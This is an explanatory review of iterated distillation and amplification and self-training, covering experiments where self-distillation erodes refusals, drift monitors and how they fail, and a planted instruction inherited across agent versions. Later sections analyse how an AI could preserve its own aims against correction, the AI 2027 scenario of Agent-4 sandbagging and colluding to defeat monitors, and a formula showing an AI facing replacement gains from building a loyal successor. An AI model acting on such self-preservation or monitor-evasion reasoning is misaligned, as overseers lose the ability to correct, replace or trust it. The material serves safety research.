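The main experiments used three sizes of Qwen3 model and five sets of competition problems. The average accuracies were:

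| Parameters | Original model, first attempt | Original model, ten refinements | Trained model, first attempt | Trained model, ten refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 34.8% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 50.5% |
| 4 billion | 55.8% | 64.3% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| 8 billion | 60.1% | 66.3% | 64.2% | 72.2% |

The reported average gain of 13.89 points is the difference between the first and last columns of results, so it includes both training and ten refinements on every test problem. Training alone raised the first-attempt score by 5.79 points, and refinement alone raised the original model's score by about 6.6. The combined gain is slightly larger than the sum of the two, which suggests that training also made the refinements more effective.

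Part of the training gain was specific to the test. The models practised on the same problems that the researchers later used to score them, though without seeing the answers. When the 4-billion-parameter model practised on one competition and was tested on three others, its average score rose by 2.4 points in one experiment and 3.1 in another. These gains are smaller than those on the practised problems, but they show that some of what the model learned carried over to other competitions.

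Repeating the loop also mattered. In one comparison, the original model wrote the reference solutions throughout training, so the references never improved. The trained model reached 74.4% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination after ten refinements, compared with 83.3% when the current model wrote the references. The examination has only 30 problems, so the difference is fewer than three problems.

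The method also corrected a few errors that voting can't correct because most copies of the model shared them. On six of the 30 problems, the most common of the original model's 64 answers was wrong. Training raised average accuracy on those six from 5.7% to 12.8%, and the most common answer became right on two of them.

In one problem, a stick has a red end, and someone repeatedly picks one of the pieces at random and halves it. The task is to find the average length of the piece with the red end after five halvings. Of eleven independent answers, three were 1/10 and two were the correct 63/256, so a vote chose the wrong one. The original model found the right argument on its eleventh attempt, and the trained model found it on its second.

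Wu and colleagues call their method an amplify-then-distill loop and cite the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Their evaluation, which covers only mathematics, shows that the loop can improve ability up to a point without a person or an answer key. They did not test whether the models stayed safe.

### A company that sells models trained by IDA

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company, calls the training behind its open models "iterated distillation and amplification". *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all built on existing Llama and Qwen models. In the company's version, amplification means using more computation to reach a better answer, with techniques like step-by-step reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses.

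Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) followed in July with four models of up to 671 billion parameters. The company reported that the largest one matched a leading DeepSeek reasoning model with reasoning chains 60% shorter, and that training its models cost less than $3.5 million in total. If these figures are right, they suggest that distilling long reasoning into a model's weights is practical at a large scale. The announcements only compare finished models with competitors, so they don't show how much each round contributed.

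Deep Cogito's April announcement calls IDA "an alignment strategy which is not upper bounded by overseer intelligence", but the company doesn't name a property that its training is supposed to preserve. Its two announcements report capability benchmarks but no test of whether alignment was preserved, such as a comparison of how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after training. The July post does acknowledge a need for techniques that can reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than people.

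### Safe answers that produced an unsafe model

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) measured safety over many updates of self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a short extra message, called a cue, and the student is trained to behave the same way without it. In the recursive version, the updated student immediately becomes the next teacher.

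The researchers ran this loop on Qwen3 and Phi-4, open models with 14 billion parameters each. The training set consisted of just 20 harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons, violence and hacking. Both models started out by refusing every request or giving a safe answer, and training used only answers that the models wrote themselves. The cue was one of three messages:

- "Excellent", which has no obvious bearing on whether to help.
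- "I like Owls", which has nothing to do with the requests.
- "Do not help with my request", a control that should make the model refuse more.

When the researchers added the harmless cues to harmful requests, without any training, the original models complied about as often as before or less often.

The researchers then tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that includes none of the 20 used in training. In the off-policy version, the model wrote its answer with the cue in view and learned to reproduce that answer without the cue. Training with the cue "Excellent" raised compliance from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. The control cue left both models about as safe as before, or safer. The pattern was the same on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful the answers are.

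On-policy training did less damage but was still far from safe. The model wrote its answer without the cue, and the cue changed only the token probabilities it was trained towards. Compliance rose to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent", and Qwen3 reached 73% with "I like Owls". On-policy training also did better in the single-distillation experiments by Shang and colleagues.

When the researchers repeated the off-policy experiment with six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the increase in unsafe behaviour grew steadily with model size. The smallest model, which was more compliant to begin with, became slightly safer. In the largest, unsafe behaviour rose by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. Larger models respond more strongly to what is in their context, so a cue may shift their probabilities further. If that explanation is right, the effect could be even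 stronger above 32 billion parameters, which the researchers did not test.

Meanwhile, the 14-billion-parameter models did as well as before on school mathematics and following instructions, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have seen nothing wrong.

### Why repetition made the difference

Two further experiments suggest that the repetition itself is the cause. In one, the researchers used ordinary supervised learning to train the original models on the 20 safe answers the models had written with the cue in view, and compliance fell slightly. In the other, they ran the off-policy method but kept the original model as the teacher throughout, and compliance didn't rise. The models became unsafe only when each update also changed the teacher.

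Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, which usually determine whether the model refuses or helps. The student learns that small change, and when it becomes the teacher, the cue shifts the probabilities a little further. This repeats each round. Their measurements fit this account, since the trained models differed from the originals mainly at the start of their answers. It is still a hypothesis, and the researchers don't yet know which cues will have this effect. If the loop runs for too long, the model stops producing sensible text.

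The result is a problem for the inductive argument behind IDA. The original model refused the training requests, and so did the amplified system, the same model with a cue. Judged by its answers, the model had the property the argument relies on at the start and kept it through amplification, yet the property still disappeared. A refusal doesn't show how close a model was to agreeing, so each update could move it closer without changing the answer, until eventually the answers changed too.

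Comparing each update only with the previous model would probably not have revealed the rise. Phi-4's 68-point rise came over about 80 updates (four passes through the 20 requests), an average of less than one point per update. On a test of 440 requests, chance alone can easily move the result by two points.

The frozen-teacher result also suggests a trade-off between ability and safety. Wu and colleagues kept their teacher fixed at the original model, and in their theory this is why the trained model can't exceed the original's ceiling. IDA needs an overseer that improves every round, but the refusals disappeared when the teacher improved every round. The trade-off is still a conjecture, because no experiment has measured both ability and safety in the same loop with a fixed teacher and with an improving one.

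### Harmless feedback and harmless prompts

A developer is unlikely to train a model on the word "Excellent" alone. In a more realistic version, a second language model played a user who praised Qwen3's answers, either as an enthusiastic learner or as someone who valued practical help. Both personas were told to accept refusals, and typically thanked the model for its clear stance when it refused. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. In the on-policy version, the simulated user praised whatever the model wrote, including unsafe answers once they began to appear.

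Training could raise compliance even when most of the requests in the training set were harmless. When five of the 20 requests were harmful and the rest were questions such as how many days a leap year has, off-policy training raised compliance to 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4. On-policy training with the same mixture lowered Qwen3's compliance to 14%, but Phi-4's reached 75%.

Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't make the models unsafe. The researchers found some harmless prompts that did, but only by searching for them. Ordinary training data is therefore less likely to cause the problem than the headline figures suggest, although a developer can't rule it out by reading the prompts.

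### How much this says about IDA

The figures of 94% and 97% describe the worst case. The researchers discarded versions of the model that produced too much broken text, then reported the remaining version that scored worst on a separate set of harmful requests. This is a reasonable way to measure how bad the damage can get, but not what a developer should expect after a typical number of updates. The study also covers only two families of models.

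Refusal is also a narrow measure of safety. A model can refuse a request without having good values, or comply without deceiving its user. Refusal tests don't measure whether a model would avoid misleading people and accept correction, which is the property that the inductive argument for IDA needs. That property might be more robust than refusal, which developers often add late in training and which mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Or it might be just as fragile and harder to test.

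The experiment differs from IDA most in its amplification step. Ten refinements can make a model better at mathematics, but the word "Excellent" adds almost no ability. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a loop that makes a model more capable will also make it less safe.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety declined in a model trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents its own problems and learns from solving them. On the study's test, the model behaved safely 63.5% of the time after reinforcement learning and 52.25% of the time after supervised training on the same kind of self-made data. This supports the concern that self-training for ability can reduce safety. It doesn't replicate the finding of progressive misalignment, which came from a different training loop and appears to have no independent replication yet.

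### Comparing each model with the first

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (*SAHOO*, 2026) built a monitoring system that measures drift from the first model instead of the previous one, to catch slow changes.

Their Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the original one in four ways:

```
drift = 0.38 × change in meaning
      + 0.29 × shift in the overall distribution of answers
      + 0.21 × change in layout and length
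      + 0.12 × change in vocabulary
```

The system stops a run if drift passes a limit of 0.44, if an answer breaks all its constraints, or if quality seems likely to fall back. The researchers tried it with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 189 tasks, for up to 20 cycles each:

| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
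| School mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Just over half of the broken constraints were fabrications, and another 28% were overconfident claims. The early cycles brought the most improvement per unit of drift, so the researchers suggest that developers might stop after five to seven cycles. Programming and mathematics have clear standards of success, whereas a more fluent answer can easily be less true. Many of the tasks people want IDA for are more like the last row of the table.

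These numbers are weak evidence that monitoring preserves alignment. The cycles improve answers by prompting, and Sahoo and colleagues don't describe training the weights, so errors had no chance to build up in them. They also didn't run the loop without monitoring, so the experiment can't show how much the safeguards helped, though they expect an unmonitored loop would have drifted more. Some results are also inconsistent, such as the share of tasks that settled down, which they give as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

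A more basic weakness is that the index counts improvement as drift, because a corrected program differs from a faulty one in its meaning and layout. The index could also miss a harmful aim if the model's answers to ordinary tasks stayed almost the same. The researchers acknowledge that it can't reveal a fault in the first model, and that a system designed to evade it might succeed. Measuring from the start is still a good principle, but developers should apply it to the property they want to keep. In the experiments with cues, a record of compliance with harmful requests since the first model would have shown the problem plainly.

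### When self-training makes a model safer

Self-training can also improve safety if the extra context is about safety. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a written specification of how it should behave. The model invented about 14,000 moral and practical dilemmas to test its understanding of the specification, and wrote a marking scheme for each. It then answered every dilemma 16 times with the specification in view and judged its own answers. The researchers then trained it to give the best answers without the specification.

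The model behaved more safely in situations quite unlike its training. In one test, it acted as an email assistant that was about to be replaced and could respond with blackmail, leaks or worse. Its rate of misaligned actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful tasks with software tools, its score fell from 22.6 to 14.8. The model didn't become much more likely to refuse harmless requests, and its scores for general ability changed by only a few points. A reinforcement-learning version produced similar but mostly smaller gains.

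*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar effect with on-policy self-distillation, which reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

These results do not rule out progressive misalignment. In *SIGMA*, people chose the specification and the areas it should cover, so the loop had an outside statement of what to preserve. In the supervised version, the original model wrote all the answers, and training made a single pass through them. This setup resembles the experiment in which a frozen teacher did no harm. It is still unknown whether the gains would last if the improved model wrote and judged the answers for a second round, then a third.

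How the model judged itself also mattered. When it scored itself during reinforcement learning using only the specification, its AgentHarm score rose from 22.6 to 26.7, but the score fell when it also used its marking schemes. Zhang and colleagues could see this because they had a separate test. The model's own judgement during training would not have revealed it.

Stated values have also persisted in longer loops, though these changed the models' prompts and not their weights. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, tried new versions in test conversations and decided when to stop. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing among the values in the prompts. In the longest run, they were still there after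 more than 100 edits, although the wording kept changing.

Each run used the same trained model for every version of the prompt, so the model's existing habits could pull the text back towards familiar values. A loop that changes the weights has no such fixed reference unless developers provide one. Stroganov also measured the content of the prompts, not whether the models behaved accordingly.

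## Whether an AI could use the scheme on itself to keep its own values

A self-training loop can run without a person, but then nobody decides what the model should keep. An AI with aims of its own might want to make that decision. If it wanted a more capable successor that still had those aims, it could take H's place in the procedure:

```
A[0]   = A
A[1]   = Distill(Amplify(A, A))
A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(A, A[n]))
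```

A, the starting version of the AI, divides the tasks, combines the answers and judges the results. The scheme now preserves agreement with A, so it could work perfectly and still harm people if A's aims were bad. If developers had aligned A well, its successors would inherit its good aims.

### What copying saves

The induction's first premise is that A[0] is aligned with the agent in charge. If that agent is a person, H, developers have to train A[0] to imitate H, and they can't expect an exact copy. An AI in charge, A, can make A[0] an exact copy of itself by copying a file.

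A can also produce training examples easily. It can run a thousand copies for a month and keep every record, so it can give each copy a task large enough to understand and isn't limited to one-day samples, as Christiano was with people. In *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the near future by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), an AI has 300,000 copies running at 60 times human speed. Those copies would do 18 million days of thinking every day, more than the 14 million that Yudkowsky thought developers would need to weed out dishonest imitators.

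A can also experiment on itself in ways that H can't. It can stop a copy of itself partway through a task, change some of the copy's weights, and rerun the task to see what difference the change made.

But having access to the weights doesn't mean A understands them. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) distinguishes two things people might call an AI's goal. One is the objective function, the rule used to score the model during training, which A could probably find and reuse. The other is whatever the model learned to pursue, which is spread across billions of weights. A would have to interpret those weights before it could copy the goal into a different network, and interpretation is one of the main problems human researchers haven't solved.

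*The AI AI safety problem* (2020), a blog post, suggests that A might still have an easier job than people, because its values may be much simpler than human values and so more stable under repeated self-improvement. This is plausible for an AI that maximises a quantity somebody wrote down, such as the number of paper clips, but less so for a language model, whose habits come from a vast range of text and many kinds of later training. Salib doubts that the goals such systems learn would look coherent to people.

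### When a copy is a rival

The second premise is that the group keeps the property its members have. Copies of one model seem likely to meet this condition, but Salib thinks they could become rivals. Suppose A's goal is "I bend as much metal as possible". A copy's goal has the same wording, but "I" now refers to the copy, so the two compete for metal.

He expects goals of this kind to be common, because training usually has to reward a model for its own actions. If developers rewarded it whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip, it would learn almost nothing about how to make one.

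It's unclear how far this applies to language models. A model that answers millions of people at once may have no preference about which copy answers whom. For models that do have such a preference, one reader of Salib's argument proposed that A could delete each copy when it finished its task and forbid copies from making more copies. A rivalry would then have little time to develop, though A would have to trust the copies to accept deletion.

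A group can also acquire an aim that none of its members has. In *AI 2027*, individual copies don't mind being shut down, since it happens constantly in their work, but the collective tries to survive and gain influence, for much the same reasons that human organisations do. The second premise fails in such a group even if every copy is exactly like A.

In the human version of the scheme, H is a different kind of mind from A[n], so H may notice a mistake that every copy of A[n] makes. When A directs copies of itself, it shares the errors they have in common. A could ask people or other companies' models to check the work, but they may not share A's aims and might try to stop the project.

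### Training a successor on the same goal

A might try to satisfy the third premise, faithful distillation, by training its successor with the same objective function that produced A. Salib explains how this could go wrong. Suppose training rewarded A for making paper clips, and A learned to make them by bending metal. A may have come to value the bending itself. Its successor, trained with the same rewards, might discover that casting clips in a mould is faster and come to value casting. The successor would score higher on the objective function, but A would regard it as a failure that used up metal.

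Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to value the wrong thing in this way. Researchers trained it to open chests in a virtual environment. Each chest needed a key, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

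This is mainly an argument against training the successor on reward. If the successor imitates what A's group does, nobody rewards it for inventing casting. But an imitator can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. In the experiments on progressive misalignment, models became unsafe by repeatedly learning from their own safe answers.

To detect a change like this, A needs to know what it values. Suppose A has only managed one client's household budget, and has always saved money where it could. It might care about the client's wealth, the client's peace of mind, or low spending for its own sake. All three values lead to the same choices in a household budget, but they would lead to different choices if A[5] ran a pension fund. A's past decisions don't show which of these values it holds. This is Armstrong's point about conditional alignment, applied to an agent's knowledge of its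 own values.

A corrigible assistant in this position would ask its user. A has nobody to ask, because it has taken the user's place.

### Keeping the original in charge

A's successors could ask A, if A is still there. In the procedure above, the original remains the overseer in every round. A could instead hand the role to each new model:

```
Original stays in charge:   A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(A,    A[n]))
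Each successor takes over:  A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(A[n], A[n]))
```

Keeping the original gives the process a fixed standard. A can store an untouched copy of itself and restart from that copy whenever it suspects a successor has manipulated it, which no human overseer can do. Keeping the original also lets A aim for something easier than copying its values, since each successor would only need the narrow form of corrigibility, with A as the user.

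However, an untouched original never becomes more capable. The oversight formula of Engels and colleagues shows how much this could matter if there are six steps of 100 points each and the overseer has a 500-point advantage. If each successor takes over as overseer, all six checks succeed 56% of the time. If the original oversees every step alone, the gap between it and the system it checks grows from 100 points to 600, and the chance falls to 7%. In IDA, copies of A[n] help the original, so it should do better than this as long as the copies are honest. But the original would then depend on their summaries, just as H does.

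Handing over the role avoids the growing gap, but the standard can then drift from one model to the next.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno which shows that a flaw can persist in such a line. One AI agent could rewrite both a second agent and the procedure it used to make improvements. The researchers planted benchmark tasks that involved websites with self-signed security certificates. To complete them, the first agent gave the second a standing instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

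That flaw was a written instruction, which anyone could have found by comparing a later version with the first. A shift in a network's aims would be much harder to see. Pu and colleagues also warn that when a system changes how it makes improvements, the checks it passed earlier may no longer be valid. An AI that hands over oversight changes part of how improvements are made in every round.

### The debate over stable self-improvement

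For years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied a general form of A's problem: how to build an agent that pursues a goal, is willing to change itself, and almost certainly pursues the same goal afterwards. Christiano doubted that this deserved special attention. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital, he describes an AI that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. When it considers building a successor, B, it must estimate the value of B's existence, just as it estimates other things. It should see that B is likely to do good if B would pursue the same goal, and should take into account any risk that B would not. Christiano concluded that developers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to such an AI.

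One worry is that an AI making a long series of changes to itself would need extreme confidence in each. A careful AI might be unable to reach that confidence, and less careful competitors would overtake it. Christiano answered that he expected only tens of important changes, where others had talked of billions. He argued that ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by more than 13, and by then the AI is so much better at design that its earlier work is obsolete. An AI could also save up small changes and check them together, which he thought would slow it by less than a quarter.

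He also argued that dangerous mistakes are rare, because most bugs make software fail. A dangerous one has to leave a program working almost exactly as intended while changing what the program is trying to achieve. He added that earlier versions could monitor their successors at work, and that a surprising situation was unlikely to cause several different monitoring systems to fail at once.

These arguments are weaker for trained networks than for edited software. Distillation produces a whole new set of weights, so the rare bug Christiano describes, a hidden change of aim, becomes an ordinary risk of the method. Keeping the series of changes short also helps only if each change is fairly safe. If each change carries a 5% risk of losing the original goal, that goal has about a 60% chance of surviving ten changes. If A built all of the monitoring systems from copies of itself, they could easily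 fail together.

In a discussion of the essay, Christiano agreed that an AI might learn to design powerful successors before it learned to make them do what it wanted, but he thought a large gap between the two abilities was unlikely. He reasoned that an AI that can tell which designs will be effective should also be able to see why it is effective itself, since the designs would use the same ideas. He found it hard to imagine an AI understanding why it was so capable but not why it was motivated to do the right things, particularly when it could ask the people who had built it.

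A participant on the other side replied that the main disagreement was about the first system. Christiano's plan needs an AI that is powerful enough to do this work and that people know is aligned, and the participant doubted whether anyone could get one.

If A only wants to preserve its own aims, it doesn't need people to know that it is aligned with them. But Christiano's answer relied on builders who could explain the AI's motivation to it. The developers of today's language models can't do that, because they don't know which aims a model learned, even though they know how they trained it. Such a model could become good at AI research by learning from published papers and experiments, but these wouldn't reveal its own aims.

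The essay discusses a related worry that if the first AI wrongly rejects some valid way of reasoning, it might build successors that also reject it. Christiano expected this error to correct itself, because an AI that wants to make accurate predictions will adopt whatever reasoning produces them. Values aren't corrected in this way, because a successor that cares too much about casting metal will not make worse predictions as a result.

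### Proofs about idealised agents

MIRI's work on tiling agents considers an agent, A, that takes an action only after proving that it is safe. Suppose A wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. A must first prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. It states that if a system of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can already prove the statement. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. A can prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable, but if each generation has to give up one of its predecessor's added axioms, a finite supply of them eventually runs out.

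This obstacle applies to agents that demand certainty, and Christiano thinks a sensible agent wouldn't demand it. People trust their own judgement because it has usually been right, and they treat it as evidence that new facts can outweigh. In his example, an agent learns both that it gives a statement a 49% chance of being true and that the statement is true, so it changes its mind. An agent like this can approve a successor based on a good record, though it could still be wrong.

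Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite their own policy or goal at any moment. A utility function scores events from 0 to 1 at each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total, with later steps counting for less. What it does with its power to change itself depends on how it evaluates the future:

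| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its future actions to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either its current or its changed policy | Adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its current goal | Its current policy, even after a change | May damage itself without seeing why that matters |
| Realistic | Its current goal | The policy it will have after the change | Makes only changes that are harmless by its current goal |

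One example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its goal with one that gives the maximum score of 1 at every step. If each step counts for 90% as much as the step before, the largest possible total is 10. The hedonistic agent gets all 10 by making the change, and no longer needs to win at chess. The realistic agent predicts that it would play badly after the change. It scores that future by games won, so it keeps its original goal.

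The proof for the realistic agent is an induction, like the argument for IDA. Suppose the agent's present policy is the best possible for its original goal. Any replacement that would do worse in some situation the agent might meet has a lower expected score than the present policy, so the agent won't choose it. The next policy is therefore also the best possible for the original goal, and the same reasoning applies again. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that change themselves only when they expect a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that the conclusion holds even when the agent breaks ties at random.

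Unlike A, these agents have an explicit goal, find the best policy with unlimited computation, and get exactly the new policy they choose. A would have to train its successor, and might not get the one it intended. The theorem also covers only the sequence of actions that the agent actually chooses. A new policy may behave badly after actions that the original would never have taken. An imperfectly distilled model will sometimes take such actions, after which the guarantee no longer applies.

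If A did meet the conditions, people might not welcome the result. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who discover that they gave it the wrong goal. If the designers meant its goal to develop as it learned, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns. By the theorem, A would want to keep its values, including any mistakes in them.

### The AI 2027 scenario

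*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AIs take over more and more of its research. It includes iterated distillation and amplification, as well as an AI that tries to align its successor to itself.

In the story *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses the scheme in March 2027 to train a model called Agent-3. For amplification, the model thinks for longer, uses tools and consults other AIs, and OpenBrain keeps the best results. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to reach those results in fewer steps. Early versions of the method work only on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding. By 2027, the models can also judge less clear-cut work, so OpenBrain can use the method more widely.

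In the story, OpenBrain uses the scheme only to increase ability. Nobody relies on it to preserve the models' aims, which change as training continues. Agent-3 tries to make the next model, Agent-4, follow the company's written rules. It fails partly because it can't tell whether it has succeeded, and partly because OpenBrain won't give up performance for safety. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence. It holds back work that would lead to its replacement, and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

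Agent-4 then has to work out what its own values are. It has many conflicting drives and can't tell which are its real goals and which are just urges or habits. It leaves most of this unresolved and builds Agent-5 with one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4 and let it grow as it wishes. An AI could avoid having to copy values it can't define by building a successor to serve it.

Agent-4 secures that loyalty by learning to understand its own network, not by amplification and distillation. It studies very small networks until it can explain them, replaces them with programs it understands, and extends its methods to larger networks until it can untangle its own. OpenBrain keeps Agents 2, 3 and 4 as monitors over Agent-5, but these older versions give little protection because Agents 2 and 3 are too weak to follow what Agent-5 does and Agent-4, the strongest of them, is working with it.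 Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system.

None of this is evidence that an AI could align a successor to itself, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues gave Agent-4 enough resources to succeed in their story. They describe *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures, and compare predicting the strategy of such AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Lifland said in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that a concrete scenario gives other people something to disagree with and build on.

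The scenario is also less closely tied to existing research than it appears. It includes the claim that self-improvement for general intelligence had already had minor successes, but one reader noticed that the link beside this claim leads to the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which covers only narrow algorithmic tasks.

### Whether a cautious AI would go ahead

If A can't be sure that its successor will share its aims, it may prefer not to build one. *The AI AI safety problem* concludes from this that a safe first AI wouldn't improve itself until it had solved the safety problem for its own successors, so people would only have to solve the problem once, at about human level.

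Salib, a law professor, makes a broader case that also covers AIs with bad aims. A more capable AI with different goals threatens A for the same reasons it threatens people: it would compete for resources and resist being switched off. He thinks A's decision depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor.

| Order | What the AI does | Danger to people |
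|---|---|---|
| It recognises the danger first | Waits until it can both improve itself and align the result | Low |
| It can improve itself, then recognises the danger, then can align a successor | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| It can align a successor before it recognises the danger | Improves itself without a pause | High |

Salib thinks the first row is the most likely. An AI has to recognise the danger before it can deliberately solve it. People of ordinary intelligence already recognise the danger, but they still don't know how to align a powerful AI. He predicts that if the choice were left to the AIs, progress would level off for a time at around human ability.

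Several readers replied that an AI can become more capable without risking its goals by running on faster processors, using better tools, gathering more information, or training narrow systems for particular jobs. Salib accepted that some of these changes are safer, but expected smaller gains from them. He also thinks a large enough increase in speed could itself change an AI's priorities, because a mind that runs thousands of times faster faces very different choices.

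Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, lists obstacles to recursive self-improvement, including the difficulty of testing a new version and possible conflict between a parent AI and its child. But he argues that an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence without recursion, by learning and by combining many small improvements to its hardware, code and goals. An AI that refused to build a successor could therefore still become dangerous.

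Another reader questioned the order of the three abilities, because an AI might improve itself by trying changes almost at random and keeping those that worked, without understanding what it was or what could go wrong. Such an AI would either reach the second row of the table or never consider the danger.

Caution also depends on what A expects to happen if it does nothing. The choice can be put as a simple comparison:

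```
Build the successor if   p × W > S

p = chance that the successor shares A's aims
W = chance that it achieves them if it does
S = chance that A achieves them without a successor
```

Suppose W is 90%. An AI that is secure in its position and has a 60% chance of succeeding alone (S) should wait until p is above 67%. An AI whose developers plan to replace it next month, with an S of only 5%, should go ahead once p passes about 6%. Salib's argument is therefore weakest for an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon, and AI companies replace their models often.

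Rivals have a similar effect. An AI that holds back may lose to one that doesn't, and CLR's *Self-improvement races* compares this to an arms race between countries. Salib expects AIs to avoid such races more easily than people do, because research in game theory suggests that they have better ways to cooperate. Each AI would have to trust the others' commitments, including those of AIs with less to lose.

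Some AIs may also have less reason for this caution than others. One reader pointed out that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paper clips, could more easily confirm that a successor shared it. An AI that had learned to care about people would find its values harder to check for in a successor, so it would have more reason to wait. If so, the hopeful argument in *The AI AI safety problem* holds for the AIs that people would trust to improve themselves, but gives much less protection against the others.
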